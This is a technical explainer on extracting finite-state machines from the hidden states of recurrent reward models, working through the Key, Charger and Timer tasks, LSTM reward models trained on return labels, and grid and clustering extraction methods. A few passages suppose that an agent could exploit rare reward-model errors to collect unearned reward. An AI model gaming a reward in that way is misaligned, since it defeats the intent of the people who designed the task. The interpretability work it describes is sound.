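# Extracting finite-state machines from the hidden states of recurrent reward models

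## Recurrent reward models and finite-state machines

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment step by step, to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, so researchers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score behaviour based on human judgments. Some reward models are recurrent, meaning they read the behaviour one step at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so that the score of a step can depend on earlier steps. Because these numbers are hard to interpret, researchers try to replace them with a finite-state machine, which has a few named states and explicit rules for moving between them. A person can read these rules and compare them with the task they had in mind.

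### Learning a reward from whole trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, ξ = ((s_0, a_0), …, (s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})), where a state describes the situation at one moment. Its return G(ξ) is the total reward it earns. People usually rank one stretch of behaviour against another, correct it, or grade it as a whole, rather than scoring single steps, so the reward model has to infer the reward for each step from that feedback. The simplest feedback is a return label, which is one number for the whole trajectory.

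Most work on reward modelling assumes that the evaluator adds up independent scores, one for each state and action: G(ξ) = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t). Such a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, because a person watching a video clip judges later events in light of earlier ones. Their appendix gives the example of gymnastics judging, where what counts as good depends on which manoeuvre in a sequence the athlete has reached. In another example, the owner of a personal robot may want a different driving style after a bad day. A traveller rating a holiday may also rely on its most intense moment and its last day instead of adding up all the days, a bias psychologists call the peak-end rule.

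To cover such cases Early and colleagues add a memory to the reward:

G(ξ) = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

Here h_t holds whatever matters about the past, δ is the rule that updates it, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The index is t+1 because, within each step, δ first updates the memory with the current state and action, then R computes the reward from the updated memory, and then the environment moves to its next state. The model assumes that events change h but h never changes the environment. The mathematics is the same whether h is in the surroundings, visible to the evaluator but missing from the state description, or in the evaluator's own head.

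A recurrent reward model copies this form with learned parts R′, δ′ and h′_0. Training adjusts them to minimise the squared gap between each return label and the sum of the predicted rewards:

Σ_i ( G(ξ_i) − Σ_t R′(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h′_{i,t+1}) )²

This objective does not tie h′ to h. Any reversible map can be applied to h′ without changing the predictions, as long as δ′ and R′ are changed to undo it. So there is no reason to expect one coordinate of h′ to represent one fact about the past, and looking for that coordinate is a poor way to check the model. Recoding h′ in this way does not change which sequences of events lead to which rewards, and a finite-state machine describes only this behaviour.

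### The Key task as a machine

The Key task, one of the five on which Early and colleagues test their models, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent moves about a unit square for 100 steps. At each step it moves 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stays put, with a little random noise added. There is a treasure zone near the top (x between 0.4 and 0.6, y between 0.7 and 0.9) and a key zone near the bottom (the same x, y between 0.1 and 0.3). Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone. Every other step gives 0. The state contains only the agent's position, so no function of the state can express this rule, because the same spot in the treasure zone can give 0 on one visit and 1 on another. The missing memory is a single bit, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the key zone.

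A finite-state machine reads symbols from a finite alphabet, not coordinates, so a labelling function must map each raw step to a symbol. Three symbols are enough for the Key task: k for a step in the key zone, t for a step in the treasure zone, and o for a step anywhere else. The zones do not overlap, so every step gets exactly one symbol.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) build alphabets from events that are true or false at each step. Each symbol is the set of events true at that step, so o is the empty set. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) has a similar "null" observation, which never changes the machine's state and always gives a default reward. This description fits o in the Key task. Methods that learn such machines usually assume that the labelling function is perfect. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic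 in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, because a robot's labels come from imperfect sensors. Extraction from a reward model has another problem. Somebody must choose the alphabet beforehand, and if the network's reward depends on a distinction that the alphabet leaves out, no machine over that alphabet can show it.

The simplest finite-state machine over an alphabet is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It consists of a finite set of states Q, a start state q_0, a transition function τ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It reads a sequence symbol by symbol, accepts it if the last state is an accepting state, and rejects it otherwise. A Moore machine instead assigns an output λ(q) to each state q, and a Mealy machine assigns an output ρ(q, σ) to each pair of state q and input symbol σ.

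A Mealy machine for the Key task needs two states, N ("no key yet"), which is the start state, and K ("key visited"). An arrow labeled k/0 runs from N to K, meaning that on reading k the machine outputs a reward of 0 and moves to K. N also has a loop labeled t/0 and o/0. K has a loop labeled k/0, o/0 and t/1, and no arrow leads from K back to N. On the sequence o t k o t t, the machine is in states N, N, K, K, K, K after each symbol and outputs rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, for a return of 2. The same six symbols in the order t t t o o k give a return of 0.

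A Moore machine for the same rule needs three states, if each step earns the output of the state that the machine has just entered. After k t the output must be 1, while after o and after k it must be 0, so the state after k t differs from the other two. The states after o and after k must also differ from each other, because a further t pays 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Three states suffice:

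| State | Output | on k | on t | on o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key yet) | 0 | K | N | N |
| K (key visited, outside the treasure) | 0 | K | P | K |
| P (key visited, in the treasure) | 1 | K | P | K |

The extra state exists only because a Moore machine attaches outputs to states, so the 1 needs a state of its own. Moving each state's output onto the arrows that enter it, ρ(q, σ) = λ(τ(q, σ)), turns the table back into a Mealy machine. K and P then have identical outgoing arrows with identical outputs, so one of them is redundant. The algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) learns a Moore machine and then uses a conversion of this kind to rewrite it as a reward machine.

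A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs rewards, but definitions differ. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a Mealy machine whose outputs are real numbers, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. In their general version, each state outputs a whole reward function over raw states and actions, which makes it a Moore machine again, with functions as outputs. Parać and colleagues attach the reward to the pair of states before and after a step. Under their definition the Key rule needs three states, because the loop at K would otherwise have to give a reward of 1 for t and 0 for o. A state count therefore means little unless the type of machine is known. The numeric Mealy version suits reward models best because they also output one number per step.

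Finite memory also limits the rewards these machines can express. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and machines with more states can express any reward that depends on the past only through finitely many patterns that regular expressions can describe. No finite machine can count without limit, as the Charger task in Early and colleagues illustrates. Each step in a charging zone raises the later reward in the treasure zone by 0.02, up to a ceiling of 1, so a Mealy machine needs 51 states, one for each level of charge. If both the ceiling and the limit on trajectory length were removed, no finite machine could represent the task. In one of their toy datasets, the memory is the position of a dial that turns by arbitrary amounts. Because that position is continuous, a finite machine can only approximate it.

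### When two histories can share a state

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. A rule needs one state for each class of equivalent histories. In the Key task, o o o and t o t are equivalent because neither contains k. The histories o o and k o are not equivalent, because the continuation t earns 0 after o o and 1 after k o. All histories without k form one class and all histories with k form another, which gives the states N and K.

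The Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957 makes this exact for DFAs. A DFA for a given set of sequences exists if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such DFA has one state per class and is unique up to renaming its states. The same reasoning applies to Mealy machines, with rewards in place of acceptance. Xu and colleagues apply the test to states, treating two as equivalent if the machine gives the same rewards on every label sequence whichever of the two it starts in.

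Minimization uses this test to shrink a machine without changing any output. It first discards the states that no sequence reaches. Then it groups the states that give the same reward on every symbol, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends two of its members into different groups. It repeats this until no group splits, and each remaining group becomes one state. For the three-state machine above, in its Mealy form, the first grouping is {N} and {K, P}. Every symbol sends K and P to members of the same group, so nothing splits, and the result is the two-state machine. An extraction method that divides the hidden space too finely produces duplicates like K and P, which minimization removes. Minimization cannot fix the opposite error, in which a single state covers histories both with and without the key.

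The phrase "every continuation" includes sequences that never occur. In the Key task, 0.4 of empty space separates the zones and a move covers about 0.1, so roughly three o's come between a k and the next t, and the sequence k t practically never arises. A machine that required at least one o between the key and the first payment would have an extra state and still be minimal, and it would agree with the intended rule on everything an agent can do. Similarly, in a driving task, Xu and colleagues' algorithm inferred a reward machine that differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable sequences. The labels don't constrain a trained network's output on sequences that never occur, and any oddities in that output can add states to an extracted machine.

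### What extraction has to find

Extraction starts from a trained network, which supplies h′_0, δ′ and R′, and from an alphabet with its labelling function. It has to find a finite set of states Q, a start state q_0, transitions τ and outputs ρ, so that the machine, reading the symbols of a trajectory, pays the rewards that the network predicts from the raw trajectory. One way to pose the problem is to look for a partition of the hidden space, a function π that assigns each hidden vector to a state. For every vector h that the network can reach, and every step (s, a) with symbol σ, the partition should satisfy

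π(δ′(h, s, a)) = τ(π(h), σ) and R′(s, a, δ′(h, s, a)) ≈ ρ(π(h), σ)

The equation for τ requires that any two vectors in the same region move to a common region on reading the same symbol. The condition on ρ requires that these two transitions give about the same reward. If both hold, and q_0 = π(h′_0), the machine tracks the network on trajectories of any length.

Trained networks satisfy this only roughly. The network reads exact coordinates, so two points in the treasure zone push the hidden vector to slightly different places even though both have the symbol t. It may predict rewards of 0.97 and 1.02 where the true reward is 1, so the person extracting the machine must decide how much rounding to allow. Small differences can also build up over many steps until two vectors from the same region diverge. Some methods choose π explicitly. Others, such as the one in *Extracting Automata from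 Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), make no assumptions about the network's internal structure.

### Network, labels and intended task

Whether an extracted machine is correct depends on what it is compared with. Fidelity compares it with the network and measures how often the two give the same output. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), which studies networks that recognise formal grammars rather than reward models, computes fidelity as the share of test strings that the network and the DFA both accept or both reject. For a reward model, the natural counterpart is the share of steps on which the network's reward and the machine's reward agree after rounding.

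Comparing an extracted machine with the training labels is a different test, and it can miss errors in the per-step rewards because the labels are returns, which constrain only sums. For example, a machine whose rewards are correct except for being 1 too high on the first step and 1 too low on the second still matches the return label of every trajectory with at least two steps.

Task match compares the machine with the rule that people intended. The 2018 study has a strict version, the success rate, which is the share of trials that yield a DFA identical to the true one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), also about language recognizers, connects the choice of measure to the purpose. Researchers compare the DFA with the network if they want to know how closely it follows the network, or check it for equivalence with the target automaton if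 they want to recover that automaton.

The difference matters most when the network has learned the wrong rule. Suppose that a reward model trained for the Key task has come to pay 1 for every step in the treasure zone, key or no key. The machine extracted from it has a single state, with the labels t/1, k/0 and o/0. Two sequences are enough to compare the three:

| Sequence | Intended rewards | Network | Extracted machine |
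|---|---|---|---|
| o k o t | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| o t o t | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

The extracted machine has perfect fidelity, matching the network on all eight steps. Its task match is poor, because two of the three rewards go to an agent that never fetched the key. Because the extraction is faithful, this fault lies in the network.

Labels may not reveal such a fault. If every training trajectory that reached the treasure had passed through the key zone first, the faulty network would fit the labels perfectly. For the Key task, Early and colleagues assembled 5,000 random trajectories, with at most a quarter that never found the key, a quarter that found the key but not the treasure, and half that reached the treasure after the key. They did not set how many of the trajectories without a key should cross the treasure zone, so that number was left to chance. There were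 evidently enough, because a model without memory predicted the returns badly.

The reverse mismatch is harder to notice. If the network follows the Key rule except after some rare detour, when it rewards treasure without a key, and the extraction method smooths this exception away, the resulting two-state machine matches the intended task exactly. A reader who trusted it would approve a reward that an agent could exploit. Only a fidelity test that includes the detour would reveal the problem. Average agreement over ordinary steps can be nearly useless for this. The treasure zone covers 4% of the square, so if an agent spread its time evenly, a machine that always output 0 would still agree with the intended rule on about 96% of steps or more.

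Measuring task match also requires a written rule to compare the machine with. Early and colleagues have one because their labels come from synthetic reward functions, not from people. When people supply the labels, there may be no such rule, and someone has to read the machine's states and transitions and judge whether they describe the intended task.

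## LSTM reward models trained on trajectory returns

The trained reward models in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* are natural candidates for extraction because they are recurrent and come with written reward rules to compare an extracted machine against.

Multiple instance learning deals with data grouped into bags, where only the whole bag has a label. Here a trajectory is a bag, its steps are the items inside, and its return is the label. Early and colleagues took one existing network from this field and built two new ones from it.

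### Memory in an LSTM

All three are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network. An LSTM keeps a vector called the cell state, c. At each step it computes three further vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate i sets how much of a newly computed candidate value c̃ to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on as the hidden state h:

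c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

An LSTM applies its gates to each cell value separately. For the Key task, a cell value could stay near zero until the agent enters the key zone, when the input gate opens and a new value is stored. From then on, a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 would preserve it. Gates seldom reach exactly 0 or 1, so a stored value can drift over a long episode.

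An LSTM with a two-dimensional hidden state h also has a two-dimensional cell state c, and the next step depends on all four values. Two histories can share the same h but differ in c, because the output gate can hide part of the cell state. Extracting states by partitioning only the h plane may therefore group histories that behave differently later.

### What each network has to store

Every network in the study starts with a feature extractor, whose few layers turn each raw step into a list of numbers (32 in the navigation tasks), and ends with a head network that outputs a single number. The part between them determines what the hidden state must hold.

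The existing design, the Embedding Space LSTM, reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the last hidden state. It doesn't output rewards, so Early and colleagues apply the head after every step to get a running return g′_t, and take the difference r′_t = g′_t − g′_{t−1} as the reward. The hidden state must therefore encode the total earned so far, as well as anything that affects later rewards. An agent can earn about 90 in one episode of the Key task, so this design needs roughly 90 regions of hidden space, while the rule needs only two. Minimization would merge the extra regions, but only if the differences are correct.

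The Instance Space LSTM applies the head to the hidden state at every step and treats the output as that step's reward. Training compares the sum of these rewards with the return label, so the hidden state no longer has to carry a running total. But because the hidden state is still the head's only input, it has to record whether the agent is in the treasure zone now, as well as whether the agent has the key. This is the structure of a Moore machine, which needs three states for the Key task: N, K and P.

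The third network adds a skip connection, which passes the features of the current step straight to the head alongside the hidden state. Early and colleagues call it the CSC Instance Space LSTM, for "concatenated skip connection". In the navigation tasks the head receives 34 numbers, 32 from the current step and two from the hidden state. The head gets the agent's position directly from the current step, so the hidden state only has to record the key. This is the structure of a Mealy machine, and two regions of the hidden space are enough. The skip connection doesn't guarantee this smaller memory, because the training objective doesn't penalise a hidden state that also stores the position.

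The Instance Space NN, a baseline, has no memory, so its rewards are Markovian and it corresponds to a finite-state machine with one state.

### Five tasks with known rules

The Key, Timer, Moving and Charger tasks share the same unit square, episode length and position-only state. In the Timer task, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 during the first 50 steps and +1 after that. In the Moving task, the treasure zone slides left and right by 0.02 per step, and each step inside it gives a reward of 1. In the Charger task, the reward in the treasure zone equals the current charge level, which rises by 0.02 per charging step up to 1.

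The fifth task, Lunar Lander, adapts a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The craft must spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover above it. Episodes last up to 500 steps.

The return labels come from an oracle, a program that applies the true reward rule. Early and colleagues built the datasets for the other navigation tasks much as they did for Key, from 5,000 random trajectories with a limit on how many could have each kind of outcome. Random actions would almost never complete the Lunar Lander task, so for that dataset they reused 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward.

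People would give weaker feedback than this oracle, because they usually rank trajectories, label fewer of them and make mistakes. The study tests only the effect of mistakes, by swapping labels between trajectories. On every measure except the Timer reward error, the CSC network stayed more accurate than the memoryless baseline trained on clean labels until at least 30% of its labels were swapped.

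Early and colleagues used two-dimensional hidden states in all five tasks. They could choose this size because they knew the rules, which told them that two numbers could hold the necessary memory. Using two dimensions also let them plot the hidden states directly. With human judgments, nobody would know the right size beforehand.

### Errors in returns and in rewards

The table gives the mean squared error on test trajectories, averaged over ten training runs. The first number in each cell is the error in the return and the second is the error in the reward per step.

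| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN (no memory) | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.24 / 0.068 | 7.764 / 0.011 | 7.783 / 0.025 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.151 / 101.8 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.689 / 0.037 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 7.313 / 0.263 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.628 / 0.005 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 0.605 / 0.073 | 5.307 / 0.026 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.125 / 0.001 |

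Memory made return predictions more accurate. On the Timer task, the root mean squared error in the return was about 11 without memory and about 0.8 for the CSC network. On Lunar Lander, the squared return error was 2.297 without memory and 0.501 for the CSC network, but these averages include only the best five of the ten runs because many of the others got stuck during training.

On the Timer task, the Embedding Space LSTM predicts returns to within about 2, but its predicted rewards are typically wrong by about 10 per step, although no true reward exceeds 1 in magnitude. Even a perfectly faithful reward machine extracted from this network would therefore reproduce useless rewards. Early and colleagues think the errors arise because the predicted rewards play no part in training. The fixed episode length probably makes them worse, since training applies the head only to hidden states from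 step 100, never to those in the middle of a trajectory.

The CSC network has a milder form of the problem. Compared with the memoryless baseline, it cuts the Timer return error by more than 99% but the reward error by only about two thirds. Some of its single-step errors evidently cancel out in the sum.

The tiny Key errors are averages that include many steps with zero reward. Since the true rewards are 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.001 could mean that the network is wrong by a full point on one step in a thousand, which is one step in every ten trajectories. If those steps all occur in the same kind of trajectory, an agent could learn to produce it.

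### Plots and hand-made probes

To see what the networks had stored, Early and colleagues plotted the two-dimensional hidden states from the best run of each network and coloured the points by the true memory. The CSC network gave the clearest plots. On the Timer task, the points lie along a curve in order of time and thin out around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes from negative to positive. On the Key task, histories with the key are separated from those without it. Each group also splits by the agent's x position, which reflects the two zones where episodes start. On Lunar Lander, a wide, sparsely filled gap separates histories with fewer than 50 steps on the pad from those with 50.

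For the Charger task, they also wrote four trajectories by hand and traced the hidden state through each. In the best one, the agent charges to 0.92 and then spends 48 steps in the treasure zone, earning 0.92 × 48 ≈ 44.2. An agent that charges only to 0.48 spends 70 steps in the treasure zone and earns 33.6. One that keeps charging after the level has reached 1 has time for only 30 steps there and earns 30. In the fourth, the agent moves in and out of the charging zone. The hidden state followed these movements, and its position indicated the charge level.

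One probe of the Key network exposed an error. In it, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there until the end, so the true return is 0. At first the hidden state sits in the region for "no key, in the treasure", but it drifts into the region for "key, in the treasure", and the network treats the agent as if it had the key. The likely cause is the training data, in which long visits to the treasure without the key were probably very rare because the selection procedure left such visits to chance.

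An extracted machine might reveal this kind of fault. Over the alphabet k, t and o, a faithful machine for this network would have a path from N to K consisting only of t's. A reader who knew that K was supposed to mean "key visited" would see an arrow into it labeled t instead of k. The probe exposed the fault only because somebody thought to try that trajectory.

Early and colleagues used only plots and probes to study the hidden space. They did not divide it into states, work out the transitions between those states or extract a finite-state machine.

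### How many states a correct machine needs

Because the true rules are available, we can work out how many states a correct machine needs before extracting one. The Key task needs two Mealy states, as shown earlier.

For the Charger task, let the symbols be c (a step in the charging zone), t (a step in the treasure zone) and o (anywhere else). Let state n mean that the agent has charged for n steps, capped at 50. On c, the machine moves from n to n + 1, or stays at 50, and outputs a reward of 0. On t it stays at n and outputs 0.02n, and on o it stays at n and outputs 0. These 51 states are the minimum, because a single t earns a different reward at each charge level. A Moore machine would need 101 states, 51 for the charge levels outside the treasure zone and 50 for the positive levels inside it, where the output is not zero.

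In the Timer task, every step advances the clock, wherever the agent is. Let state n mean that n steps have passed, with n again capped at 50. The symbol t gives a reward of −1 in states 0 to 49 and +1 in state 50. State m can be distinguished from a later state n by waiting 50 − n steps, because t then gives +1 to the history that started in n, which has reached state 50, and −1 to the one that started in m, which has not. This gives 51 states, or one more or fewer if the reward switches a step later or earlier.

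The Moving task needs a larger machine, with 80 states, because its treasure zone takes 80 steps to complete a cycle. The machine also needs a finer alphabet because the zone's edges move by 0.02 at a time. The alphabet has 50 symbols for narrow columns of the agent's position at the height of the treasure, plus one for everywhere else.

| Task | What the memory records | Mealy states |
|---|---|---|
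| Key | whether the agent has visited the key zone | 2 |
| Charger | charging steps so far, up to 50 | 51 |
| Timer | steps elapsed, up to 50 | 51 |
| Lunar Lander, without its small bonus for steady flight | steps on the pad, up to 50 | 51 |
| Moving | position and direction of the treasure zone | 80 |

These counts suggest that the clumps in a hidden-state plot don't reliably show the number of states. The Key plot has too many clumps because each group splits by starting position, which doesn't affect the reward. Minimization would merge these duplicates if their rewards and transitions matched.

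The Timer plot suggests too few states. The curve thins near step 50, which suggests two states, "early" and "late". But the machine can have only one transition from "early" on the symbol o. If it loops back to "early", the treasure gives a reward of −1 forever. If it leads to "late", the treasure gives a positive reward after a single step. The correct machine has to divide the unbroken early part of the curve into 50 pieces, and the plot doesn't show where to divide it.

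Neighbouring states are also hard to separate for different reasons in different tasks. In Charger, two neighbouring charge levels give different rewards at the next t, but the difference is only 0.02. The CSC network's typical reward error on that task is about 0.03, so a single reward can't reliably distinguish them. Several steps in the treasure zone would help, because the difference adds up, and a coarser machine may be good enough for some purposes. In Timer, the rewards differ by 2, which is easy to detect, but states 0 and 1 behave identically until 49 more steps have passed. A method that tests only short continuations would wrongly merge them. The Timer network also spreads the change from −1 to +1 over two steps, so a machine faithful to the network might need a state with an intermediate reward that the true rule doesn't have.

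### Later work on reward models with memory

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a finite-state machine extracted from a reward model trained on return labels or preferences, though several lines of work have come close.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, retrained the LSTM design of Early and colleagues on real human preferences. The human judges were the researchers themselves, who compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of trajectory segments per dataset. The probability that a judge prefers segment A to segment B follows the Bradley–Terry model:

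P(A preferred) = exp(Σ r_A) / (exp(Σ r_A) + exp(Σ r_B))

where Σ r_A and Σ r_B are the summed predicted rewards of the two segments. Both segments have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally and leaves the probability as it was. A machine extracted from such a model could therefore pay 0.3 for every empty step and still fit the preferences perfectly. Before comparing it with an intended rule, someone would have to remove that constant.

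In a maze navigation benchmark, agents trained on the LSTM's rewards scored 24.3 on average, only slightly better than the 20.2 of agents trained with a memoryless reward model. Agents trained on the true task reward scored 58.8. On robot-arm tasks, the LSTM's agents did slightly worse than the memoryless model's, scoring 68.7 against 72.8. Earlier movements matter in the maze, and an LSTM that had learned to remember the relevant ones should have done better there, so it is unclear what its hidden state stored.

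Kim and colleagues instead propose a transformer, which takes a window of earlier steps as input and has no recurrent hidden state. It did much better in the maze (49.4), but it offers no hidden space to partition, though methods that only query the network's outputs could still apply. The researchers plotted its rewards over time along with the weight it gave to each step, and noticed that the weights spiked when the simulated ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. They also found that people and scripted judges often disagreed about which segment was better, which is a reason for caution about results that rest on oracle labels alone.

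*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) makes learned rewards readable by training reward models as decision trees. Each tree scores a single state, so the model stores no history to recover.

Other papers recover finite-state machines without a reward network. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) infers them from observed rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers them from an agent's behaviour, as does *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), which assumes no access to rewards or symbols. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* builds reward machines by asking which of two sequences is better. It mentions distilling preference models into a readable form as a possible application, but its experiments use known reward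 machines.

*RLAF* (2025) starts with a given automaton, uses it to rank trajectories, and trains a reward model on the rankings. Such a model would be a convenient test for extraction, because the extracted machine could be compared with the correct one.

The closest test of whether a recurrent network has learned a task's states used policies rather than reward models. Allchin (2026, *When Does Reward Teach State?*) trained recurrent networks to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. The agent chose about half of the symbols, the environment chose the rest at random, and the only reward came at the end. Allchin knew the automaton, so he could train a linear classifier to read its current state from the network's features. On an automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even, a network trained with a weak algorithm did no better than random play, and the classifier did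 no better than guessing. The same type of network learned the state perfectly when trained to predict it directly.

Allchin also found that permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, caused particular trouble. The trained networks failed the state test on 86 of the 103 he had set aside for testing. The Key machine is not a permutation automaton, since k sends both N and K to K, and neither is the Charger machine, since c sends both 49 and 50 to 50. The Moving machine is one, because every symbol advances the cycle by one step. Moving is also the navigation task on which the CSC reward model had its largest return error.

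That match is only suggestive. The moving edges of the treasure zone may be hard to learn whatever the structure of the machine. In one of Early and colleagues' toy datasets, pressing a switch toggles it, so the two-state memory is also a permutation automaton. On that dataset, the CSC network had a return error of 0.140, compared with 3.337 for a model without memory. Return labels for whole sequences may be easier to learn from than a single reward at the end of an episode.

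## Dividing the hidden space by grid or by clustering

The oldest extraction methods choose the partition π directly, by dividing the hidden space into regions and treating each region as a state. Wang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), reduce most of them to one procedure that groups the hidden vectors into states, connects the states with arrows labeled by symbols, and minimizes the resulting machine. Nearly all the networks in these studies were language recognizers, which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, so the methods need some changes to work on reward models.

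### A grid over the hidden space

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on strings of 0s and 1s. The hidden state of such a network is a list of N numbers between 0 and 1. One of them doubles as the output, and the network accepts a string if that number is above 0.5 at the end. To extract a DFA, they proceed as follows:

1. Cut the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals. This divides the hidden space into q^N boxes, each a candidate state.
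2. Take the network's initial hidden vector. The box that contains it becomes the start state.
3. From that vector, feed the network each symbol separately and note the box where the new vector lands. Draw an arrow with that symbol from the old box to the new one.
4. If the box is new, keep the vector that landed in it and later feed every symbol from there. If an earlier vector already reached the box, draw only the arrow.
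5. Go through the boxes breadth first, which means handling every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on. Stop when every box reached has an arrow for every symbol.
6. Mark the boxes where the output is above 0.5 as accepting, and minimize the machine.

Their worked example has two hidden numbers and q = 3, so there are nine boxes. From the start box, one symbol leads back to the same box and the other leads to a second box. The second box leads to a third and a fourth, and the search ends after reaching six boxes. The resulting DFA accepts the strings that do not contain 000. Minimization reduces it to four states, which record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or already contains 000.

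The number of boxes grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state:

| Hidden numbers | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 100 million |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^30 | 10^64 |

The method is usable because its breadth-first search visits only the boxes that the network reaches. The search ends quickly when the hidden vectors sit in a few tight clumps, even if the grid is enormous, but it may not end in any reasonable time when they are spread out. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* cites evidence that this rapid growth in the number of visited boxes is unavoidable with LSTMs and with GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network.

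On a reward model, each arrow would also be labelled with the reward that the network predicts for that step. Step 3 is harder because a reward model takes coordinates as input, and a symbol such as t covers a whole zone of them. The options are to pick a specific point, such as the centre of the treasure zone, or to try several and check whether they all lead to the same box. Early and colleagues' navigation LSTMs have two hidden values and two cell values, so the grid needs four dimensions. Each cell value can grow by up to 1 per step and has no fixed range, so the outer edges of the grid must also be chosen.

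### Choosing the resolution

Different values of q can give different machines, even after minimization. Omlin and Giles call a machine consistent if it classifies every training string correctly, and they look for the smallest consistent machine. In practice they extract machines for q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at the first consistent one.

To test this rule, they generated a random DFA with 10 states and trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden numbers, on its first 1,000 strings. They then extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. These are the average error rates on new strings:

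| Test strings | Network | Smallest consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 strings of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 strings of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The extracted machine was far more accurate than the network it came from. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors to its internal states becoming unstable on long strings, and a machine with discrete states cannot drift in this way. The advantage shrinks when the network has learned little. With only 100 training strings, the networks misclassified 48.5% of strings of length 100, while the smallest consistent machines misclassified 38.5%.

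This is an excellent result for someone who wants the grammar, but it should worry someone who wants to use the machine to check the network. The extracted machine hides mistakes that the network makes. On strings of length 1,000, the two must disagree at least 4.5% of the time, because their error rates differ by that much.

The same could happen with Early and colleagues' Key network, whose hidden state drifts while the agent waits in the treasure zone without the key. If one box covers the whole no-key region, a single t from the first vector that lands there moves the hidden state slightly but not out of the box. The search then draws a loop labeled t/0 and never feeds a second t, so it returns the intended two-state machine and misses the drift. A finer grid would split the region into several boxes and recover the path of t's from N to K.

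Preferring the smallest consistent machine therefore favours task match over fidelity to the network. To check a reward model, it would be better to raise q until the machine's rewards agree with the network's on long sequences, including unusual ones, even if this produces a larger machine.

### Clustering the recorded vectors

A grid's boundaries do not depend on where the hidden vectors lie. In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, used the vectors to determine the regions. They trained networks with four or five hidden units on small languages with two to seven states, including four of the Tomita grammars, a standard test set. They recorded the hidden vector at every step of every training string and grouped the vectors with k-means. This algorithm starts with k randomly chosen centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to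 the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Each cluster became a state. To find its transitions, Zeng and colleagues set the hidden state to the cluster's centre, fed in one symbol, and found the centre nearest to the new hidden state. After minimization, the extracted machines were equivalent to the true ones. The results were more reliable with many clusters, such as 20, even though no true machine had more than seven states.

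With clustering, the number of network steps needed to build the transition table doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For 20 clusters and three symbols, it takes 60 steps, one from each cluster centre on each symbol. But a centre is an average, so if a cluster covers two separate clumps, its centre may be a vector that the network never produces. Another way is to read the transitions off recorded trajectories by noting which cluster follows which on each symbol. Recorded trajectories contain only sequences that occur, so they leave out unnatural ones such as a k followed directly by a t, but some entries in the table may stay empty.

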